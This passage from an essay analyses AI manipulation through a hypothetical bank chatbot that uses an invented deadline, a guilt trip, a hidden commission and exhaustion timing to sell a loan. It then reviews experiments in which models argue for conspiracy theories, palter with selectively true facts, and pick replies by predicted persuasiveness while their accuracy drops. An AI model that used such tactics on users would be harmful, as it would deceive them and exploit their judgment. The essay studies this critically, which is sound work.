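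Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, propose a looser definition. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly affects another person's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking herself what was affecting her. Vulnerabilities include habits that nearly everyone shares, such as following the crowd, as well as one person's particular fears or money troubles. Persuasion and coercion have to be open, because an argument or a threat has no effect until the other person understands it. People who later discover a hidden influence feel that someone has played them.

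The definition works best on (e). Ana can check every figure on the screen, but she cannot see there that the bank chose the hour. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people with suspected depression only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Such advertisements could be entirely true. They also treat deception as a kind of manipulation, because giving someone a false belief is one way to influence them covertly. The invented deadline therefore counts as well.

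Version (c) is harder for Susser and colleagues, because Ana can see what the chatbot is doing when it says it will be disappointed. The philosopher Anne Barnhill points out that a person can recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty and act on the guilt. Susser and colleagues reply that the manipulator in such cases is usually trying to hide the tactic and failing. Strictly speaking, they say, the attempt has not succeeded, because someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when she decides. This seems too optimistic about guilt, which often persists after people recognise where it comes from.

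Other philosophers say that only the intention has to be hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. That fits (d), where the chatbot poses as an impartial adviser, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because he is open about wanting it.

### Bad reasons

In (a), the chatbot shows Ana facts that bear on whether she should borrow. Some philosophers define manipulation as interference with the link between a person's reasons and her decision. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

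Renzo's second possibility matters because the loan may well be the cheapest Ana could find. If she takes it because of a false deadline, he can still say that the bank manipulated her, even though she made a good choice. His account also explains why the trick works only on someone who reasons from "the offer ends tonight" to "I had better decide tonight."

It is less clear which kind of reasons someone must interfere with to count as a manipulator. Suppose Ana wants a convertible she can barely afford, and the chatbot keeps steering her attention towards sensible hatchbacks. The chatbot is interfering with her reasons if they depend on what she wants, but helping her to follow them if they depend on what is prudent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this approach is difficult to evaluate until its defenders say which kind of reason they mean.

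Gorin's own example raises another difficulty. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she doesn't care about it herself. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, think this looks like manipulation because she uses the voters purely as instruments, even though they have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion. If so, (a) may be manipulation too, since the bank may give accurate costs only because its tests showed that doing so sells more loans. Gorin could say that the bank's way of choosing what to tell Ana fails to track reasons, even when it happens to give her good ones. Still, it would be odd to say that the bank manipulated Ana by giving her accurate costs, and the politician seems more a hypocrite than a manipulator.

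### Tricks

Another account extends the idea of deception beyond beliefs. A liar gives someone a false belief, and on this view a manipulator may also give her a misplaced emotion or draw her attention to the wrong thing. Robert Noggle developed the idea in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulators as knowingly disguising bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill adds that manipulation makes the target fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically not in her interest.

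Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is the standard example. He leads Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicion and a jealousy so extreme that Othello kills his wife. The bank does something similar on a small scale when it gives Ana a false belief in (b), unwarranted guilt in (c) and, by leaving something out, misplaced trust in (d). Breakey (2023) argues that silence can be manipulative even when the motive is better. In his example, someone gives accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but deliberately omits facts that she thinks would mislead the other person.

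Noggle's account needs a standard for what the ideal settings are. In 1996 he used the influencer's own view, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be true. If the employee who wrote the midnight message sincerely thought the offer was ending, she passed on an error but did not manipulate anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this answer with Egon, who cares only about satisfying his own desires and believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. When he lies to people or plays on their fears, he is moving their levers towards what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he can never manipulate them for his own ends. Werner also imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student to frighten her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to be afraid. It is hard to believe that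 his sincerity keeps this from being manipulation. Other philosophers use an objective standard instead, but reasonable people disagree about how worried Ana should be about owing £9,600.

The trickery account also has trouble with open pressure. If a colleague says he will sulk for a week unless Ana takes his Saturday shift, he has told her the truth, and avoiding a week of sulking is a real reason to agree, so she may be right to give in. It doesn't clearly cover (e) either, because Ana was already anxious when the bank made its offer and the bank moved none of her levers.

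### When an appeal to emotion is fair

Not every appeal to emotion is manipulative, so defining manipulation as any non-rational influence on a decision is too broad, though it might cover all of these cases. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Asking a bully how he would like the same treatment is meant to make him feel something, and it is among the most ordinary forms of moral argument.

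Emotions can also be reasonable responses to the facts, as anger is to an injustice and fear is to a serious danger. Suppose that the chatbot in (a) added, "If you lost your job, you would still owe £200 every month. Imagine how that would feel." It would be trying to make Ana afraid of a real risk, and the fear might help her understand what the figures mean. But she has no reason to feel the guilt in (c), because the program loses nothing when she declines, and the guilt doesn't help her judge whether she can afford a car.

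An appeal to emotion is fair when the emotion suits the facts and helps the listener notice what matters. People often disagree about whether it does. During the 1964 American presidential election, a television advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and hinted that the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that people often treat the advertisement as a textbook case of manipulation, though it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Whether the fear was fitting depends on how dangerous Goldwater was. A voter who thought the danger was serious could have defended the advertisement as a vivid way to make a sound point.

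### Pressure

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but she feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden and her co-authors count cases like this as manipulation, which they place between rational persuasion and coercion in how much pressure it puts on someone. The doctor did not coerce the patient, because she could have refused without overwhelming difficulty.

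Version (c) is almost the same case with a chatbot in place of the doctor. The account also covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain with accounts based on hiding and trickery. It does not cover (d), because a concealed commission puts no pressure on anyone. So most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. Even that claim needs care, because an honest deadline would also put pressure on Ana, and few people think a shop manipulates its customers by holding a sale that really ends on Sunday.

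Pressure and trickery often work together. The doctor could make the patient's next appointment unpleasant, but the chatbot cannot be hurt and holds no grudge, so its disappointment can put pressure on Ana only if she half believes in it. Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation generally has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. This describes (c) well, but manipulation can also involve only one of the two, as in pure nagging or pure misdirection.

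### Definitions that cover both

In 1978, Joel Rudinow offered the simplest way to combine the two. He first proposed that a manipulator uses deception or pressure, or plays on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that will stop the other person from resisting, so his final definition is deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It covers (b) and (d) as deception and (e) as playing on a weakness. It also covers (c) if the bank believes that Ana hates to let anyone down. These verdicts match what most people would probably say, but the definition does not explain why deception and playing on weakness belong together.

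Rudinow's own main example doesn't fit the definition perfectly. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife, and the admitting officer refuses. He tells her he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Police officers later talk him down, bring him back and suggest an overnight stay, and she admits him. Smith tricked the police into thinking he was suicidal. He never fooled the admitting officer, but he changed her situation so that she had little choice. Noggle calls what happened to the police psychological manipulation and what happened to her situational manipulation. If situational manipulation counts, a company can manipulate customers without directly affecting their states of mind, for example by closing its cancellation phone line.

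In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to identify what trickery and pressure have in common, and he now defines manipulation as inducing a mistake. Trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads her to act against her own better judgment, which philosophers call *akrasia*. In (c), Ana might conclude that the loan is too expensive and sign anyway to end an awkward conversation. The weak point is the claim that giving in to pressure always means acting against one's better judgment. A father who buys his daughter the phone after a week of nagging may calmly decide that peace is worth the money. He seems to have made no mistake, but she still seems to have manipulated him.

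Michael Klenk looks for the common element in the manipulator. On his account, a manipulator is careless in that he chooses a method because it works and disregards whether it shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. Coercers differ because they have to care about reasons. A robber, for example, needs his victim to see the threat of being shot as a good reason to hand over the money. Klenk's account explains what (b) to (e) share, because the bank chose each tactic to sell loans. But it also brings back the problem of the politician, since a bank could be equally careless in (a) and give accurate figures only because they sell. Jongepier and Klenk also ask whether careless influence is manipulation where nobody owes anyone this kind of care. A man choosing a cologne for a date, for instance, probably doesn't consider whether it shows the other person a reason to like him.

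In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen gave up the search for a strict definition. He thinks people call influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a machine. Several features make that description more apt, including exploiting a vulnerability, hiding how the influence works, causing effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. No set of these features is necessary and sufficient, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Counterexamples to such a view are hard to find, which is both an advantage and a reason for suspicion. An employee who asks whether the bank may hide its commission would learn only that doing so resembles manipulation in some respects.

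Lawmakers and ethics committees may not need a perfect definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests defining manipulation roughly as influence that fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This fits (b) to (e) fairly well, but we still have to work out what respecting that capacity involves.

### Where the accounts disagree about Ana

None of these philosophers wrote about Ana, and some of the verdicts below are open to argument.

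| Account | (a) Accurate costs | (b) Invented deadline | (c) Disappointment | (d) Hidden commission | (e) Tired and anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence: Susser and colleagues | No | Yes | Only an attempt, if Ana sees through it | Yes, if her trust counts as a vulnerability | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons: Gorin, Renzo | No for Renzo, perhaps for Gorin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
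| Trickery: Noggle in 1996, Mills, Barnhill | No | Yes | Yes, if guilt is out of place | Yes, if she thinks the advice is impartial | Doubtful |
| Pressure: Faden, Beauchamp and King | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness: Rudinow | No | Yes | Yes, if the bank is playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake: Noggle in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, if she signs against her better judgment | Yes, if she thinks the advice is impartial | Yes, if she signs against her better judgment |
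| Carelessness about reasons: Klenk | Depends on why the bank gives them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features: Cohen | Hardly | Strongly | Partly | Partly | Strongly |

Every account counts the invented deadline as manipulation, and nearly all of them allow the accurate costs, so these two versions do little to help us choose between definitions. Version (e) is more useful. Waiting until someone is exhausted before selling her a debt seems worse than keeping quiet about a commission, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it using a definition based only on trickery or only on pressure. This counts in favour of Renzo's account, on which the bank wants Ana to decide when she is least able to respond to her reasons.

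The disagreement about (c) is over whether recognizing a tactic protects people from it, which psychologists could test. The verdict on (d) depends on what customers expect. Customers know that a car dealer profits from the sale, so he doesn't mislead them by not mentioning it. Ana may reasonably assume that her bank doesn't profit from another company's loan.

### Harm and loss of autonomy

The bank's conduct is worse if the fake deadline stops Ana from finding a cheaper loan the next morning, because she loses money. But harm can't fully explain why the deadline wrongs her, since the bank's loan may be the best available. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues more generally, on grounds of welfare, that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Ana presumably knows better than the bank what she would have to give up to pay £200 a month, so a method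 that prevents her from using that knowledge will tend to leave people like her worse off, even if it sometimes does no harm.

A more common explanation is that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions that are really her own. Susser and colleagues say it can do so by leading people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not authentically theirs. If someone asked Ana why she signed at 11:50 at night, she might mention the interest rate and never know how much the late hour influenced her.

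In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that autonomy has relatively little to do with the wrong of manipulation. She pointed out that manipulators usually depend on their victims' choices rather than taking them away. Only Ana, for example, could decide to sign. Buss also denied that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. People falling in love flatter each other and hide their worst habits, and few would want a courtship conducted entirely by argument.

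Defenders of the autonomy explanation reply that someone can keep her values and her power to choose but lose some of her ability to get what she has chosen. Ana has autonomously decided to get to work as cheaply as she can. The false deadline doesn't change that aim, but it makes her worse at achieving it. On courtship, the defenders can say that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would welcome it. Someone who enjoys a suitor's flattery has not agreed to the same treatment from a lender.

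These replies succeed for single decisions like Ana's, but they don't show that manipulation reduces a person's autonomy in general. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. One bad evening with a chatbot probably leaves Ana about as capable of running her life as before.

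### Using someone's judgment against her

Mills's remark about reasons as "causal levers" recalls the complaint that manipulators treat people as mechanisms rather than respecting them as persons. In 1980 Thomas Hill drew from Kant's discussion of the duty of respect the idea that people should try to reason with one another and avoid using non-rational techniques to influence each other. Following Kant too closely is risky because he had a rather intellectual picture of human reason. If respect allows only unemotional argument, even the fair appeals to emotion discussed above are disrespectful.

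Renzo's version avoids this problem. He thinks calling the victim a mechanism is slightly inaccurate, because the manipulator needs her to go on thinking. In (b), Ana compares the loan with her other options, works out that she has no time to look further, and decides. The bank has arranged things so that each of these sensible steps helps it make a sale. A thief who took £1,600 from her purse would use her property for his own ends, but the bank uses her judgment. Kant thought the capacity to reason and choose was central to a person's humanity, so on Renzo's view this is an especially clear case of treating her humanity merely as a means.

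This explanation fits how people feel when they find out. Unlike burglary victims, victims of a con are often angry with themselves as well as the culprit, because their own reasoning helped him. Noggle's 2025 account, which holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, fits these feelings less well. Critics reply that it doesn't capture why people experience manipulation as a violation. If Ana made the same mistake by misreading a leaflet, she would be annoyed, but nobody would have wronged her.

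### Is manipulation itself the wrong?

In 2023 Sophie Gibert argued that manipulation has no distinctive wrong of the kind philosophers had been looking for. She claims that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The bank in (b) lied to Ana, and she plausibly has a right that her bank not lie to her. In (d), she may have a right to know when her adviser is working for someone else. Gibert thinks that once these rights explain what the bank did wrong, calling it manipulation adds nothing to the explanation.

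Her view is harder to apply to (c) and (e). Nobody has a general right that others hide their disappointment. In (e), the bank may have breached Ana's privacy by reading her messages for signs of stress, but suppose she had told the chatbot herself how tired she was. Someone could then say she had a right not to receive an offer timed to catch her at her weakest. That seems true, but it sounds like a right against manipulation under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the rights in Gibert's account should be ones people already have reason to believe in.

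Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, breaks the terms of a particular relationship. This helps with (d), because silence about a commission is worse from a bank that offers advice than from a dealer across the road.

Cohen rejects even a presumption against manipulation. One reason he gives in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* is that no single feature that makes manipulation wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but it does little to defend the bank. If one manipulator deceives people and another exploits their exhaustion, the lack of a common feature doesn't excuse either of them.

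### Manipulation for the listener's own good

Suppose the bank thinks Ana cannot afford the loan, and the chatbot exaggerates the risk of default to put her off. She keeps her savings and takes the bus. If manipulation wrongs people only by harming them, she has no complaint, but many people would feel that she does.

Susser and colleagues explain this by saying that manipulation harms how someone decides, whatever the result. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his flat even though a decorator might do it better. Renzo answers that a well-meaning manipulator makes the other person's happiness his goal, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The bank has still imposed its own goal on Ana, even if that goal is her solvency.

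Manipulation is harder to object to when it supports a decision the other person has already made. A woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner might be tempted to go back, and a friend might manipulate her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, though they would prefer him to have found an honest way. Defenders of autonomy can accept both judgments by saying that he interferes with her autonomy in the short term to protect it in the long term.

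The same dispute arises over nudges, small changes in how institutions present a choice that are meant to help people choose better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Both figures are true, and a surgeon has to mention one first, so defenders say that choosing the helpful order can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, choosing a presentation for its non-rational effect isn't justified just because every presentation influences people somehow. Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because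 labels help people think, but they suspect that a cafeteria is manipulating customers when it puts healthy food at eye level so that they will take it without thinking. They add that such a nudge may still be justified.

People who worry about manipulation can become condescending. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. Suppose Ana borrows more than she needs because she has always wanted a car with heated seats. Evidence that she was manipulated has to come from how the bank influenced her, not from her choice.

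### Five questions

Barnhill thinks that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. The rival accounts suggest several features to look for. Together, the following five questions let us compare very different cases, though they don't add up to a definition, and a bad answer to one of them doesn't prove that the influence was wrong.

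1. *Are the reasons ones the speaker has grounds to think sound?* This comes from the accounts based on reasons and trickery. It asks about grounds because Egon and the racist principal show that sincerity is not enough, while an honest adviser can have good grounds and still turn out to be wrong. The invented deadline fails. A selection of true facts can fail too, if the speaker knows that what she has left out would change the picture.

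2. *Would the influence survive disclosure of who speaks and why?* Here the hidden-influence account is right about something important, even though some manipulation happens in full view. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. For Ana, one can ask whether the offer would still persuade her if the chatbot added, "We earn commission on this loan," or "We waited until you were tired." The second sentence would probably lose the sale.

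3. *Does it use pressure or a weakness?* Faden and her co-authors supply the first half of this question and Rudinow the second. It is needed because some tactics survive disclosure. Ana may know exactly why the chatbot claims to be disappointed and still find it hard to say no.

4. *Whose ends does it serve?* Barnhill's point about self-interest and Renzo's about imposed ends both lead here. Serving the bank is no offence by itself, since an honest sale serves both sides. The question is whether the influence also serves what Ana is trying to achieve, as she understands it. Someone else's idea of what is good for her does not settle the matter.

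5. *Did its makers take care over how it works?* This is Klenk's question, and Marcia Baron similarly describes manipulators as reckless about how they get their way. It applies even to accurate figures, if the bank would have replaced them with false ones as soon as those sold better. It also applies when nobody chose the offending words, as may have happened with Marta's yearly plan. If "I'll be disappointed" survived only because it sold loans, someone at the bank could still have checked why it worked.

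## Chatbots that change beliefs with factual claims

The bank's chatbot had five ways to sell Ana a loan. Nearly every account of manipulation allowed the one in which it only gave her accurate costs, so factual argument looks safe. Chatbots have also changed the most minds in experiments by using factual argument. We can use those experiments to ask whether persuading people with facts always respects them.

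### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as certainty or control, and that believers therefore ignore evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence. A man who has read about the moon landings for years can probably point to a shadow in a photograph that his friends can't explain and a general leaflet won't mention, but a language model can respond to that specific detail.

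Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, received their reasons and rating, with instructions to argue them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

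Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Average belief among those who had discussed their theory had not risen again ten days or two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims from sample conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

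The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found they screened participants inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the researchers said a reanalysis supported their findings. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. Belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months, so the main result seems to have survived, though the figures given in points above predate the correction.

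These dialogues look very much like rational persuasion. The model addressed the reasons people had given, and nearly everything it told them was true. But the researchers had instructed it to persuade, and they could not guarantee that its claims would be accurate. It helped that most of the theories were false, because the model could argue against them with accurate claims.

### Why the dialogues work

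Later experiments examined why the dialogues persuade people. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people. The effect persisted in most versions but disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the dialogues also worked on those who thought they were talking to a human, so people don't seem to be persuaded merely because they believe the arguments come from a computer. Participants who believed their partner was an AI used slightly simpler language, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, but the logic of their arguments was much the same.

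The method also extends to harder subjects. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied it to beliefs with centuries of prejudice behind them. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could still counter the theories, even though little debunking material existed so soon after the events and it had to admit when nobody yet knew the answer.

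These experiments suggest that people respond to evidence more readily than many psychologists expected. But the evidence was mostly good, so the experiments don't show whether its quality mattered.

### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the researchers allowed the models to lie.

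| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, a model free to lie could promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it could debunk one. In the first two experiments, people rated the promoting model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. That preference may not be reliable, because the debunking model had slightly better ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments.

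Arguing for the truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by less than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to suspect privately.

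The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the promoter's effect by roughly two-thirds and made no clear difference to the debunker's. In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer made its assigned case, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did make the case, it was less convincing than it had been without the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without that instruction. It usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade.

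But the instruction did not remove the effect entirely. GPT-4o could still raise belief with claims that were nearly all accurate, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. For example, a model could tell someone that the American government once secretly drugged its own citizens, denied it and destroyed many of the files, and leave them to conclude that it is also poisoning them from aeroplanes, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in the individual claims.

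### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Fact-checking can't settle most political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

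The models received one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences and listens sympathetically. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

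Training also affected how persuasive a chatbot was. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The table compares several such changes by their effect on opinion and on the share of claims that an automated checker rated accurate.

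| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

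Three of the four changes made models more persuasive but less accurate. In the combination of settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

False claims don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, and the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and begins to invent others. If so, the falsehoods are a by-product of quantity, but they still mislead the people who believe them.

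Elections show the same pattern. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among 2,306 Americans, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

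Policy facts again worked better than talk about the candidates' characters. But Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to stick to the truth. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that models may exploit gaps in what they "know". A voter would have no way to notice this, because both chatbots sound equally well informed.

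### How much personal information adds

Many people fear that a chatbot will tailor its arguments to each listener. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it did not reliably beat a human.

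In the much larger British experiments, by contrast, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds, the most elaborate of which used nine facts about each person and their written reasons for their opinion. The two results are hard to compare because Salvi's team measured the odds of greater agreement and used an older model in a single, fairly short debate. The British results deserve more weight on political opinions because the sample was larger.

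Choosing arguments to suit someone's age or party also differs from answering her own reasons, as the conspiracy chatbot did, because it treats her as an example of a type rather than a person with a view. Neither experiment tested a chatbot with the kind of information Marta gave hers, such as how she felt at two in the morning and her mother's name. Tests using a few demographic facts may be a poor guide to what a chatbot could do with months of private conversation.

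### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

Comparisons with ordinary internet users don't show whether a skilled person could match these systems. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 experiments, and AI was more persuasive than every human group. Listeners discussed one of ten British policies by text, without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. The ordinary online workers competed for £10, while the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

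| Persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. In coaching, they practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their results was small and could have been due to chance.

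The last experiment measured action as well as opinion. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do the same, with instructions to explain in concrete terms what donations achieve. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

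The comparison probably overstates AI's advantage somewhat. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can smile and see when someone is losing interest, but here they had to type to strangers. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so canvassers couldn't paste in paragraphs they had written in advance. The results show that AI is the better persuader in text chats, where chatbots usually operate, but provide little evidence about face-to-face canvassing.

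### Choosing claims for their effect

Habermas hoped that public discussion would let people follow "the unforced force of the better argument". Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot can keep them from doing so even if everything it says is true.

Tom, the shopkeeper, wants his high street to stay open to cars. Suppose a campaign to close it sends him a chatbot that works like the one with the scoring model, drafting a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one predicted to persuade him most. One draft is about a town where shops took more money after the cars had gone, and another is about a town that lost a third of its shops. The first draft scores higher, so Tom reads that one. After six rounds he has read a dozen accurate and relevant facts, and he sensibly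 concludes that the evidence favours closing the street.

Tom's reasoning is good only if the facts he is shown are a fair sample. A drug can look effective even to a careful reader if its maker publishes only the trials that went well. Tom can examine every claim the chatbot shows him, but the information he most needs was in the drafts it threw away. On Renzo's account this would be manipulation, because the campaign relies on Tom's judgment while selecting facts to lead him to the answer it wants.

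Human advocates select facts too. A barrister leaves out whatever hurts her client, and few people say she manipulates the jury. But jurors know whose side she is on, and a second barrister will answer her. Tom hears from only one chatbot, and he may be used to consulting chatbots as he would an encyclopedia.

A barrister and the scoring model also select facts differently. The barrister has to consider whether a fact supports her case, if only because her opponent will attack it if it doesn't. The scoring model has no such check because it measures only the listener's reaction, as the training scores behind Marta's chatbot may have done. It will still often give higher scores to relevant facts, since they tend to change people's beliefs more than irrelevant ones.

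### More claims than anyone can check

In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spent reading and typing. If Tom needed two minutes to check each claim, he would need about 74 minutes to check them all. Debaters call a similar tactic the Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, who used to raise more objections than his opponents had time to answer.

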